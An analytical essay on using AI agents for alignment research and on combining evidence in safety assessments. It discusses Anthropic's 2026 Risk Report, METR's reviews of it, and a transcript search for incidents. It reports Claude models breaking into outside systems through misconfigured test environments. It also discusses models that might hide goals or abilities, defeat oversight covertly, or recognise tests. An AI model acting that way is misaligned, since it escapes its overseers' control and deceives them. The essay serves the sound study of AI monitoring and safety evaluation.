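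The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Carlsmith wants agents that match the best human researchers, while several of the institute's worries concern systems well beyond that level. Carlsmith also accepts that a mistake in a safety argument may leave no chance to try again. The main disagreement is about how much of the work resembles normal science. Many single experiments do, but combining their results into a judgement about whether a new model is safe looks more like conceptual research, because it partly depends on how the model would behave in situations that nobody can test.

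Carlsmith's strongest reason for trying to use agents in alignment research is the lack of a good alternative. If agents greatly speed up capability research while alignment depends on a few slow human researchers, those researchers may run out of time. Human research has the same faults, which supports this case because avoiding agents would not avoid the errors. It does not show that agents are safe to rely on, because ten papers that share a flaw are misleading whether people or agents wrote them.

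Cotton-Barratt draws the line in a different place and divides the work that agents might take over into three types:

- Empirical research designs and runs experiments once people have decided what to aim for.
- Conceptual research works out what alignment should mean, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
- Direct work makes a particular system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or monitoring it during training.

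Cotton-Barratt expects agents to take over empirical research first. The choice of measures then matters more, because agents will soon be able to pursue whatever measures people give them. For conceptual research, where progress is hard to verify, Cotton-Barratt suggests collecting good examples to train models on and building benchmarks. An overall safety assessment depends heavily on conceptual research, so the assessment could become the slowest part of the work as experimental results become plentiful.

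Direct work could eventually include having a model help guide its own training by considering whether each change would make it more aligned. This would use the model's full abilities, but it would be safe to start only if the model already cared enough about being aligned. Researchers would again need a safety assessment to establish that first.

### METR's review of a real assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of such an assessment. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable unreleased model called Model 2. In one section, Anthropic considers whether a misaligned model with access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them, or with safety research, in a way that leads to catastrophe, and rates the risk as low. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment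 concerns* (2026), the rating in February had been "very low", and the company raised it because its models had broken into outside systems.

The first of the argument's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to defeat Anthropic's oversight without leaving signs. Several other claims depend on this one. Anthropic has found no severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier models or in its alignment tests, but that is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. If the first claim is wrong, several lines of evidence become unreliable at once, as in the five-test example. Anthropic lists this possibility among the assessment's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

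In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They found Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training less persuasive as reasons. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

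So METR accepted the conclusion for a different reason, which matters for the next model. An argument from limited capability gets weaker with every improvement in capability, while good evidence of alignment might still apply to a similar successor. The capability argument is also not fully independent of the other evidence, because a model able to hide its goals might be able to hide some of its abilities.

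Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the underlying evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had reached a similar verdict on a different risk in May. In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that one missing answer had been counted as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests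 of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

For the August report, METR also examined the section on automated research, this time with extensive access to internal data. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is progress at twice the pace it had before AI sped it up. The company judged, with reduced confidence, that it had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR estimates the acceleration at 1.9 times, which is close enough to two that reasonable choices of data could put it on either side.

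These reviews support the institute's claim that combining evidence is difficult, but they give much weaker support to the claim that agents make it more difficult. A miscounted survey answer is an ordinary mistake that outside reviewers found. The errors that most worry Bowkis and colleagues would be ones that METR also missed.

### A search with a gap in it

The break-ins show how one omission can affect a whole assessment. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on agents to find the relevant transcripts, and that the agents missed a set containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Until then, any conclusion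 about how often such incidents occurred was based on incomplete transcripts, however carefully people had read them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is far better coverage, but finding four known cases is weak evidence of how many unknown ones a search would miss. A search that misses one serious incident in five would still find all four 41% of the time. A second reader from another developer, or people reading a random sample of the transcripts that the first scan did not flag, would give more independent evidence.

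The incidents also have a common cause. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. They therefore give more evidence than four unrelated incidents would about how Claude behaves in that situation, and less about how it behaves elsewhere. They also show that alignment researchers get some real-world feedback without a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that lessons from models whose misbehaviour is easy to catch may not apply to stronger models.

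### When a model reviews its own assessment

The August report also contains Claude's short review of the misalignment assessment. Such a review can be useful to a laboratory because a model can read 186 pages closely and look for contradictions, missing steps and claims that go beyond the evidence. People can check each objection it raises, whatever the model's motives.

A model's approval of an assessment that clears it is weak evidence that the model is safe. If aligned and misaligned models were equally likely to endorse such an assessment, an endorsement would leave a 20% risk of misalignment at 20%. A model with the same blind spots as the agents that did the research might also miss the errors they missed.

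A model that is given only the draft can find faults in the reasoning, but it can't notice that nobody collected a particular set of transcripts. A useful record of the review would include the exact model, its instructions, the files it could open, its full response and the changes people made afterwards. A laboratory could also plant a few errors in the draft and count how many the model finds.

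### Evidence that others can combine for themselves

Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that companies' safety claims are still too general for anyone to confirm or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions instead of trusting the evaluator's. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and outside scientists could tell which evaluators do careful work.

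Openness would especially help people notice shared assumptions, because an outsider may see one that everyone inside a company takes for granted. But openness will be limited, because companies will keep some technical details secret.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to make the evidence easier to combine. An agent could regularly replace a large collection of papers with a few new experiments that capture what the collection established. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new experiments alone, and its accuracy would be the score. People could read the smaller set properly. But if the original papers shared an error, the new experiments could repeat it and still score highly.

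They also propose testing review directly. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team, helped by agents, would try to find them. Repeating the test with people hiding the errors would begin to provide the missing comparison between human and agent mistakes.
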